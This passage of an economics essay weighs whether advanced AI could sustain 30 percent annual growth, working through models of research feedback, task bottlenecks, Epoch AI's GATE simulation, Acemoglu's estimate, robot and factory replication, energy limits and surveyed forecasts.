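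Capital receives about 42 percent of American income today, which suggests a b of roughly 0.42 and a sum of 0.74. If AI did all the research while people kept their other jobs, growth would rise for a time, but on these numbers it would not keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research alone may not produce the transformation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), on which much of this literature builds, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can explode if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas, and that bottlenecks can prevent this if the automation is incomplete.

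AI research may have higher returns than research in general, because better software makes each AI researcher more productive. If research effort equals computing power times software efficiency (A), then A appears on both sides of the idea equation, and its growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−φ). Software progress then accelerates whenever λ is larger than φ, even without new chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such feedbacks across several research sectors with the economic feedback from output to research spending. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI trends, output approaches infinity within six years when all software research is automated, even though only 5 percent of the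 work in other sectors is.

That would be a small amount of automation for so large an effect. The effect depends on research continuing to respond to effort far outside the range anyone has observed. The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, because extra researchers help only as far as people can split a problem into separate tasks and recombine the results. For example, a two-year drug trial would still take a long time with a million AI chemists. The article still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, though the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

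The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that output can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time taken by each turn of the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. Training a model or running an experiment takes some minimum time, and once AI developers reach that minimum, progress can be very fast without heading for infinity. Ord adds that the usual models include gains in AI's efficiency but not in its intelligence, so they may understate what is possible. His argument about time weakens predictions of a singularity more than predictions of 30 percent growth, which would only need a loop that takes years, not minutes.

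### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main objection to explosive growth is that production consists of many tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs someone to perform surgery. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

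The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. If Yᵢ is the output of task i, and all tasks matter equally, total output is

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Yᵢ over all tasks)

If every Yᵢ starts at 1, Y is also 1. If machines then do half the tasks without limit, 1/Yᵢ falls to 0 for those tasks, the average of 1/Yᵢ falls to 0.5, and Y rises to 2. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey made up of equal stretches. If a traveller moving at a steady speed could cross half the route instantly, their average speed would only double. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks without limit, the average of 1/Yᵢ falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would complete that rise in a little under nine years. After that, it would grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tenth of the tasks.

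This calculation assumes everyone stays in their old job. Erdil and Besiroglu let people move to the tasks that aren't automated. If machines take over 90 percent of the tasks, ten times as many people can work on each remaining one, and output rises by another factor of ten. The total rise is then hundredfold, equal to more than 17 years of growth at 30 percent. The next table shows the total rise in output for different values of σ, with and without people moving.

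| Share of tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.3, people stay / move | σ = 0.5, people stay / move | σ = 0.67, people stay / move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3-fold / 2.7-fold | 2-fold / 4-fold | 4-fold / 8-fold |
| 90 percent | 2.7-fold / 27-fold | 10-fold / 100-fold | 100-fold / 1,000-fold |
| 99 percent | 7-fold / 720-fold | 100-fold / 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold / 1,000,000-fold |

The table's large entries assume unlimited machine output, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The table also doesn't show how long the increases would take. A hundredfold rise spread over 50 years is growth of less than 10 percent a year.

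Growiec and Prettner's argument for an AI takeover is also a bottleneck argument, and the table can be used to estimate roughly how tight the bottleneck is. Suppose people keep the most important decisions, and these make up 1 percent of all tasks. With σ at 0.5, and with no workers moved into these tasks, output could rise a hundredfold before human decisions stopped it from growing further. That would allow 30 percent annual growth for more than 17 years. With σ at 0.3, it could last about seven and a half years. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but it suggests that human control rules out permanent 30 percent growth much more clearly than a decade of it.

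### How easily one task replaces another

Most estimates of σ come from studies of how firms substitute machines for workers. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a meta-analysis they cite, and mention other recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They regard such figures as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because firms can also respond by changing which tasks they automate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. If machines do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and no workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises less than sevenfold at the bottom of that range and almost five-millionfold at the top. The published estimates are therefore far too imprecise to settle whether automation could produce 30 percent growth, and they might not hold in an economy full of AI.

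Computers offer a more direct test. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income that goes to computers instead fell from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that past computers did not replace most other inputs, but weaker evidence about AI that can do jobs those computers could not.

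In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching takeoff in growth. In his model, machines replace people in producing goods and services while technology improves at a given rate. If a takeoff were approaching, capital's share of income should be rising, information technology should be a growing share of the capital stock, and productivity growth should be accelerating. Most of these signs were missing, and the trends that pointed towards a takeoff were too slow to produce one within decades. His data predate current AI systems, so his tests are worth repeating.

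Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past automation had contributed to growth. They split production into tasks and used ChatGPT to estimate when machines had taken over each one. By their estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They call the ChatGPT step a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved in the business sector as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

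They then simulated the future, with σ at 0.3 and automation in both production and research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the business sector as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Growth in this version passes 30 percent, but only after decades well below that rate.

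The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the same work, gives growth of 13 percent a year by 2040 for the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

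The first 50 years of the slow scenario favour the sceptics, but growth eventually climbs to 19 percent a year when the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The formula for this rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1 percent and Φ is the combined strength of the feedbacks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.97 would give 32 percent. Nobody can measure the feedbacks that precisely, so the model supports slow acceleration over the next few decades much better than any particular limit on growth after that.

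In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them must be fixed before growth speeds up much, whereas an attacker only has to exploit one. An AI that is superhuman at programming but at nothing else would add little to output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If he is right, the world could face much of the risk years before it sees much of the growth.

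### Benjamin Jones and Davidson

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and called 30 percent "very unlikely", mostly because of bottlenecks. When an economy gets much better at producing something, its price falls, and people spend their money on things the economy still produces inefficiently. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester, but corn had become so cheap that such feats hardly register in GDP. Agriculture once made up about half of American output and now makes up a couple of percent. Jones sees the same pattern in computing, where calculations per dollar have grown by more than 30 percent a year but overall growth has not accelerated.

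Davidson replied that output could rise a long way before this happened. AI could give everyone as much expert medical advice, teaching and legal help as they wanted, and it could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. He noted that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average output per person was about $10,000. Raising everyone to the level of the rich would require a hundredfold increase, or roughly 30 percent growth a year for 18 years. Jones answered that this described poor countries catching up. Weak property rights, corruption and conflict keep many countries from using the technology that already exists, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems.

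Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. The results differ because Davidson used a σ of two-thirds, while Jones's result corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. With a σ of 0.5, as in the worked example, income would double. At any of these values, automating half of all tasks cannot sustain 30 percent growth for much more than five years unless people also move to the remaining work.

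Jones and Davidson ended closer together than they began. Jones allowed that 30 percent growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than 30 percent growth forever. Davidson agreed that such growth became less plausible the longer it lasted, though he thought it could last longer if the economy counted consumption by AIs and robots. Both found it hardest to believe that growth in human consumption would never slow, as in the extinction-risk models.

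### If machines can do every task

Bottlenecks of this kind disappear if machines can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when capital can perform every task, output is again proportional to capital, and growth explodes however low σ is. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the assumed rate of human improvement. Anyone who grants that transformative AI exists and that people use it everywhere therefore can't also object that human bottlenecks will limit growth.

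Part of the objection still holds, though, because automating a task does not always make it possible to get more and more out of it. In Benjamin Jones's example, self-driving cars replace every driver, but a second car does not get a passenger home any sooner, and too many cars cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires new inventions, which may require experiments that take years. Customers may also want a person for some jobs, however good the machines are. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class, calming a patient with dementia at night and playing professional sport. A robot could probably learn to play football, but fans might not pay to watch it.

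The most useful measure is therefore the share of the economy's tasks, weighted by cost, that still need people, and how quickly that share is shrinking. Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes a similar approach for research. Economists would use AI benchmarks to estimate how much of the work in each field AI can do, how well it does that work, and how much the remaining work limits progress.

Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that, if capital's share of income stays stable, 30 percent growth requires machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year with σ at 0.3, or about an eighth with σ at 0.5. At a sixth a year, people would keep only about 1 percent of their present tasks after 25 years. The simulations start with automation rates of 1.7 percent a year, based on the whole business sector, and 4 percent, based on the computer industry. Total growth is a poor early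 guide to whether automation is fast enough, because in the slow version of the simulations, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in near-stagnation look the same for the next 75 years.

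## Simulations, physical limits and the speed of adoption

Growth theory does not establish how quickly machines would take over tasks or how quickly the physical economy could expand around them. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

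### How the GATE model works

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed simulation that produces explosive growth. In this model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips, and research on better hardware and software. The planner makes these choices to maximize people's well-being over time, giving less weight to later years.

Chips and software together provide "effective compute", where doubling the software's efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The planner uses some of this compute to train AI and the rest to run it.

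AI automates no new tasks until its training passes a certain amount. Beyond that point, every tenfold increase in training automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. If the whole range spanned a factor of 100,000, for example, each tenfold increase would automate a fifth of the tasks that people still did at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that effective training compute has recently grown more than tenfold a year. At that pace, full automation in this example would take about five years.

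Running the AI supplies "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task equals the computing power assigned to that task divided by the computing power needed to match one human worker. Human and digital workers combine with capital to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output.

The model also includes some physical limits. Expanding the chip supply quickly costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production. About 30 percent of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. To limit waste heat, the model caps total computing at what the most efficient possible conventional chips could do with 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

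Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

These rates depend on automation continuing to spread. With GATE's elasticity, unlimited digital workers in 30 percent of tasks would raise the economy's combined labour input about 2.5-fold, even if all the displaced people moved to other tasks. If capital grew in proportion, that would be enough for about five years of 20 percent growth.

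Potlogea and Ho then assumed less favourable conditions, in which companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks and still passed 30 percent at around full automation.

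### What GATE gets wrong

GATE's default settings give world growth of 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho themselves call this extremely unlikely, and it astonished the hosts of the economics podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI says the model's outputs are not Epoch's forecasts.

The model reaches such high growth so early because its planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced at the time, committed $500 billion. Adding the research and investor assumptions lowers the planner's figure only to about 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE lets AI without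 a body replace people in every task, although much of that work would need robots or other equipment. Leaving out the costs of that equipment would increase how much the planner invests in chips.

Other critics think GATE is too conservative. It holds technology outside AI constant, so AI never discovers a better material or a cheaper way to build a house. It also rules out explosive progress in AI software alone, because in the model software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent a year.

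GATE gives better evidence about growth near full automation than about when automation will happen. It supports the theoretical result that growth could be very fast before machines do everything. But it leaves out robots, so it gives little evidence about whether construction and manufacturing could keep up.

### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a very different result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method starts from a standard approximation, in which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. The calculation has four steps:

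1. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance.
2. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI would cut labour costs in those tasks by about 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is about 14 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

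Output rises somewhat more than productivity because businesses also invest more. Potlogea and Ho summarise his result as a rise of less than 2 percent in American GDP over ten years.

The largest difference from GATE is the share of tasks that AI takes over, which is 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's estimate and 100 percent under full automation. But even with 100 percent in Acemoglu's formula and the same 14 percent saving, productivity would rise by only 14 percent in ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year. The rest of the gap comes from what happens after AI takes over a task. In Acemoglu's model the task becomes moderately cheaper, whereas GATE's economy can run far more digital workers than the number of people they replaced, and it reinvests the proceeds.

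Acemoglu's approximation works for small changes, and he applied it to the AI he expected within a decade. His estimate is a reason to doubt that such AI would transform the economy, but it does not show what would happen once AI can do everything.

### From faster research to faster growth

GATE's critics are right that AI could also speed up its own improvement. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors examine this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the paper as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR wants to know whether the rapid AI progress of the past five years will speed up further.

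Even a very strong research loop might not produce 30 percent growth by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At the leading economies' usual growth of 2 percent a year, income per person rises 7.2-fold in a century, and the same rise in a decade would require growth of 22 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think progress could be faster still, because they expect far more AI research effort than a century of progress in a decade would require. But they also expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

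### Would output grow as fast as computing?

Growiec and Prettner instead base their 30 percent figure on Moore's Law, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu use for falling hardware prices, a dollar buys about 32 percent more computing each year, slightly above that range.

The total amount of AI computing has grown much faster. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it has more than tripled every year. Better hardware explains only a small part of this growth. The rest comes from spending, which must have grown roughly 2.5-fold a year. If spending started at half a percent of world output and kept growing at that pace, it would exceed half of world output in little more than five years. The recent boom is therefore a poor guide to long-run growth,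 and Growiec and Prettner were right not to use it.

But Moore's Law alone does not imply steady 30 percent growth either. Suppose the economy always spends the same share of its output on chips, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year. If output rose in step with computing, the larger output would buy more chips, and those chips would also be better. Growth would then keep accelerating unless something else held output back by just enough to keep growth at 30 percent.

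As a rough rule, growth in computing adds to output growth in proportion to computing's share of total production costs. Computers received about 3 percent of American business income, as noted in the previous section. At that share, 30 percent growth in computing adds less than one percentage point to output growth. For computing to produce 30 percent output growth, its share would have to be about 22 percent if computing kept growing at its recent pace, or 100 percent if it grew at the pace of Moore's Law.

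Full automation would raise computing's share, because computers would do work that people are now paid to do. In a 2001 model by Robin Hanson that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40 percent. But even if a computer could design a house and direct the robots that build it, the house would still need land, cement and timber, and doubling computing would not double the supply of bricks. Food production needs fields or greenhouses, and many people who need care may want it from a person. Growth in computing would reach these parts of the economy mainly through robots and factories, so how fast those can multiply matters more than Moore's Law.

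### How fast robots and factories could multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that works almost around the clock puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so if the employee's work costs $50,000 a year, the robot earns $250,000 a year. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, and they allow another $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and wear. The robot would then pay for itself in less than six months. If its earnings were spent on more robots, the number of robots could double twice a year.

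This estimate holds only while robots are scarce. As they multiply, they compete with each other and the price of their work falls. For a stock of $100,000 robots to grow by 30 percent a year from its own earnings, each robot must earn at least $55,000 a year. That is less than a quarter of what MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, so earnings could fall a long way before growth dropped below 30 percent. Robots would probably also become much cheaper. If their cost fell by 20 percent with every doubling of total production, as it did for solar panels, a 100,000-fold increase in production would bring the price down from $100,000 to about $2,500.

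Such robots would first have to become more dexterous. MacAskill and Moorhouse say general-purpose robots in 2025 are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but they expect AI to solve this problem.

Factories take longer to copy than robots do. New power stations and high-tech factories typically take one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated factories could build an equal number of new factories in two years, and the economy uses 75 percent of its factories to do this. The number of factories then grows by 75 percent every two years, or 32 percent a year. The table extends this example to other building speeds and shares, without accounting for wear.

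| Time for factories to produce an equal number | 25 percent used to build factories | 50 percent | 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 percent growth a year | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 2 years | 12 percent | 22 percent | 32 percent |
| 3 years | 8 percent | 14 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 years | 5 percent | 8 percent | 12 percent |

An economy can build one factory faster than it can reproduce itself. Tesla could build quickly in Shanghai because a huge economy supplied the steel, machine tools and electricity, much as China and Hong Kong supplied Shenzhen. For the whole world to grow that quickly, the suppliers would have to multiply too. Capital worth about two and a half years of output, the American ratio in the previous section, would take two and a half years to reproduce if people consumed nothing. Thirty percent growth therefore looks physically possible for an automated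 economy, but only if it can reproduce itself slightly faster than today's economy could and people reinvest most of its output instead of consuming it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a much faster example from biology. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which shows that complex machinery can reproduce very quickly. They don't predict that industry would match this speed, and they note that industry, unlike fruit flies, needs planning permission.

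### Energy, materials and heat

People use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. If energy use rose in proportion to output, output could grow 10,000-fold before it required all of that sunlight, which would take 35 years at 30 percent a year. If solar panels covered the whole planet and turned a fifth of the sunlight into usable energy, growth at that rate could last 29 years. A more realistic limit might be a hundredfold increase, which 30 percent growth would reach in less than 18 years.

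Energy use can grow more slowly than output. The energy needed per unit of world output has fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year in recent decades. The table shows how long 30 percent growth could last if this decline continued or became much faster.

| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | Until energy use has risen 100-fold | 2,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 29 years | 35 years |
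| 2 percent | 19 years | 31 years | 38 years |
| 10 percent | 29 years | 48 years | 59 years |

If energy efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, it would allow only a few extra years of 30 percent growth. Energy use would stop rising only if the energy needed per unit of output fell by 23 percent a year. That is conceivable if most growth came from better software, medicine and entertainment, but not if it came from robots building more robots.

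Energy from space could extend these limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar farms in space could supply over a billion times as much energy as people use today. That would allow only about 80 years of 30 percent growth if energy use grew as fast as output. No source of energy in the solar system could support the permanent growth in the extinction-risk models unless output could eventually grow with almost no additional energy.

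The economy would have to build the equipment to capture sunlight long before the sunlight ran out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a hundredfold increase in energy use would require the sunlight falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. Their figure leaves out losses in the panels, so panels that convert a fifth of the light would need about five times the area. With today's designs, the panels in their calculation would need 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits contain about 6.6 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the Earth's crust holds far more copper in lower concentrations, and that engineers could find substitutes. Both points are reasonable, but a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to open, and at 30 percent growth the economy would need the hundredfold increase within 18 years.

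Heat also limits energy production, especially from sources other than sunlight. If fusion reactors produced a hundred times as much energy as the world uses today, they would release heat equal to about 1 percent of incoming sunlight. This would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the Earth would warm by tens of degrees if this energy production reached half the power of incoming sunlight.

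Climate damage could also reduce the benefits of growth much slower than 30 percent a year. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. In their more optimistic case, which they compare to an industrial revolution, income per person grows by 4.1 percent a year in 2100. If governments do little to reduce emissions, the world warms by 4.2°C by then, and climate costs cancel about a quarter of the economic gains from AI. With the best carbon tax, the loss falls to about 1 percent of the gains. The growth rates are assumptions taken from other research, so the study is evidence about the climate costs of growth but not about how fast growth could be.

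These limits allow 30 percent growth to start and, in principle, to last a decade or two, but a century of it is very hard to imagine.

### The objections and how much they weigh

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why AI that can replace most human workers might still not produce explosive growth, and judged how likely each was to block it.

| Objection | Likely to block explosive growth? | Main reply |
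|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | unlikely | The economic and military rewards are too large for lasting worldwide restrictions |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | unlikely | Output could rise about a hundredfold first |
| Automation takes many decades | unlikely | Computing and software improve too quickly |
| People cannot make AI reliable enough | unlikely | Automating most tasks would still raise output greatly |
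| Official statistics miss the growth | unlikely | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research becomes too difficult | very unlikely | More AI workers could raise output without new technology |
| People prefer human work | very unlikely | The preference would have to cover too much of the economy |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | very unlikely | None of them could replace workers in general |
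| The laws of physics limit output | very unlikely | The limits are too far away |

**Regulation** could restrict the training of large AI models, their use in places such as hospitals and courts, or the data developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They also point to Britain's bans on exporting industrial technology. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the bans.

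This is good evidence that useful technology spreads, but weaker evidence that it spreads quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a few countries need to allow rapid growth, because their economies would soon dominate the world's, but this could still take a decade. If a country that produces a tenth of world output grew at 30 percent a year and the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, it would need more than nine years to produce half of world output, at which point world growth would be about 16 percent.

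**Delays in automation** slow growth by spreading the same total gain over more years. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold increase in output, which would mean growth of 12 percent a year if spread evenly over 80 years. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible period between the first large economic effects of AI and full automation. Over that period, a 10,000-fold increase means growth of 26 to 36 percent a year, but a hundredfold increase means only 12 to 17 percent. Their reply therefore depends on how much full automation would raise output as well as on how long it takes. They add that most of the increase would come near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

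Their most plausible version of this objection concerns physical work, because robots could take much longer to improve than software. We could learn little about that delay from early adoption figures if they mostly measured chatbot use in offices.

**A preference for human work** could preserve some jobs even if machines did them better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human workers for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. Even if the figure were 25 percent and other goods were poor substitutes, they calculate that output could rise eightfold as people moved into the remaining jobs. That is enough for almost eight years of 30 percent annual growth.

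They also argue that the physical economy could grow explosively even if this preference held back measured output. More factories, energy and weapons would still transform the world. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts that AI would have large effects, but it doesn't support the case for accepting extinction risk, which depends on what people consume.

**Unreliable AI** would have a similar effect to a preference for human workers, because people would have to supervise it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that supervision could plausibly block explosive growth if it left a quarter of tasks to people and tasks were poor substitutes for one another.

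Several objections can add up to a serious doubt even if each is unlikely to be right. Suppose each of the five that Erdil and Besiroglu call unlikely had a 15 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, and each of the four they call very unlikely had a 5 percent chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be only 36 percent. But they are related, which makes it more likely that they all fail together. For example, if AI turned out to be extremely good at solving problems, it could probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

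Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks, and they consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their estimate is somewhat higher than the one-in-three minimum that Davidson gave in 2021. However, their definition requires only a single year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent, which is a much weaker condition than the permanent 30 percent growth in the extinction-risk models.

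## Forecasts, market prices and economic data

Most published forecasts of growth under advanced AI are far below 30 percent a year, but many of them concern AI that falls well short of doing every job. Bond prices suggest that investors are not confident of explosive growth, and current economic data show no sign of it. But neither is strong evidence about how fast an economy would grow if machines could do everything.

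### Individual forecasts on one scale

Forecasts differ in whether they give an annual growth rate or a total gain over ten years, and in whether they cover the United States or the world. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) converts several well-known estimates into annual growth in world output per person, which has averaged about 2.1 percent since 1950.

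The highest forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings a year would be growth of 300 percent. Elsewhere in the essay, he says only that growth in the tens of percent is plausible. He was describing a possibility, and O'Neill and colleagues draw a more definite path from it, with 15 percent growth in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028.

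The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy that automates all work over 20 years. In their baseline, growth settles at 18 percent a year once automation is complete. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent. That is at most half of Growiec and Prettner's figure, though they quote his estimate of extinction risk along with those of other company heads.

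Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. The table shows how much each rate would raise output in ten years.

| Source | AI assumed | Growth per year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
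| Aschenbrenner | self-improving AI within this decade | 30 percent or more | 14-fold or more |
| Korinek and Suh | full automation, after 20 years | 18 percent | 5.2-fold |
| Amodei | very advanced AI | 10 to 15 percent | 2.6-fold to 4-fold |
| Goldman Sachs | widespread use of recent AI | 2.7 percent | 1.31-fold |
| Acemoglu | limited use of recent AI | 2.2 percent | 1.24-fold |
| Trend since 1950 | none | 2.1 percent | 1.23-fold |

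Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects growth of about 5 percent a year before that happens. If he is right, people would face the extinction risk without receiving the faster growth that could justify it.

O'Neill and colleagues think the forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect machines that can do almost anything, while most economists do not. Researchers can test this explanation by asking all survey respondents to assume the same AI capabilities.

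### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran such a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

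Respondents forecast average growth of American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They first gave forecasts based on their own view of AI, then assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents were reminded that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

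| Group (median forecast) | Own view, 2030 | Own view, 2050 | Rapid progress, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

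All the medians are far below 30 percent. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their typical range for growth by 2050 under that scenario was 1 to 7 percent. Some of the AI experts gave answers well above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues capped answers at 10 percent before combining them.

The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected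 AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

The economists' other answers show that they imagined an economy in which people still do much of the work. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and care and service jobs to rise to 57 percent of the labour force. Such an economy still has bottlenecks and is not fully automated, so their forecast of 3.5 percent growth is weak evidence about transformative AI as Growiec and Prettner define it.

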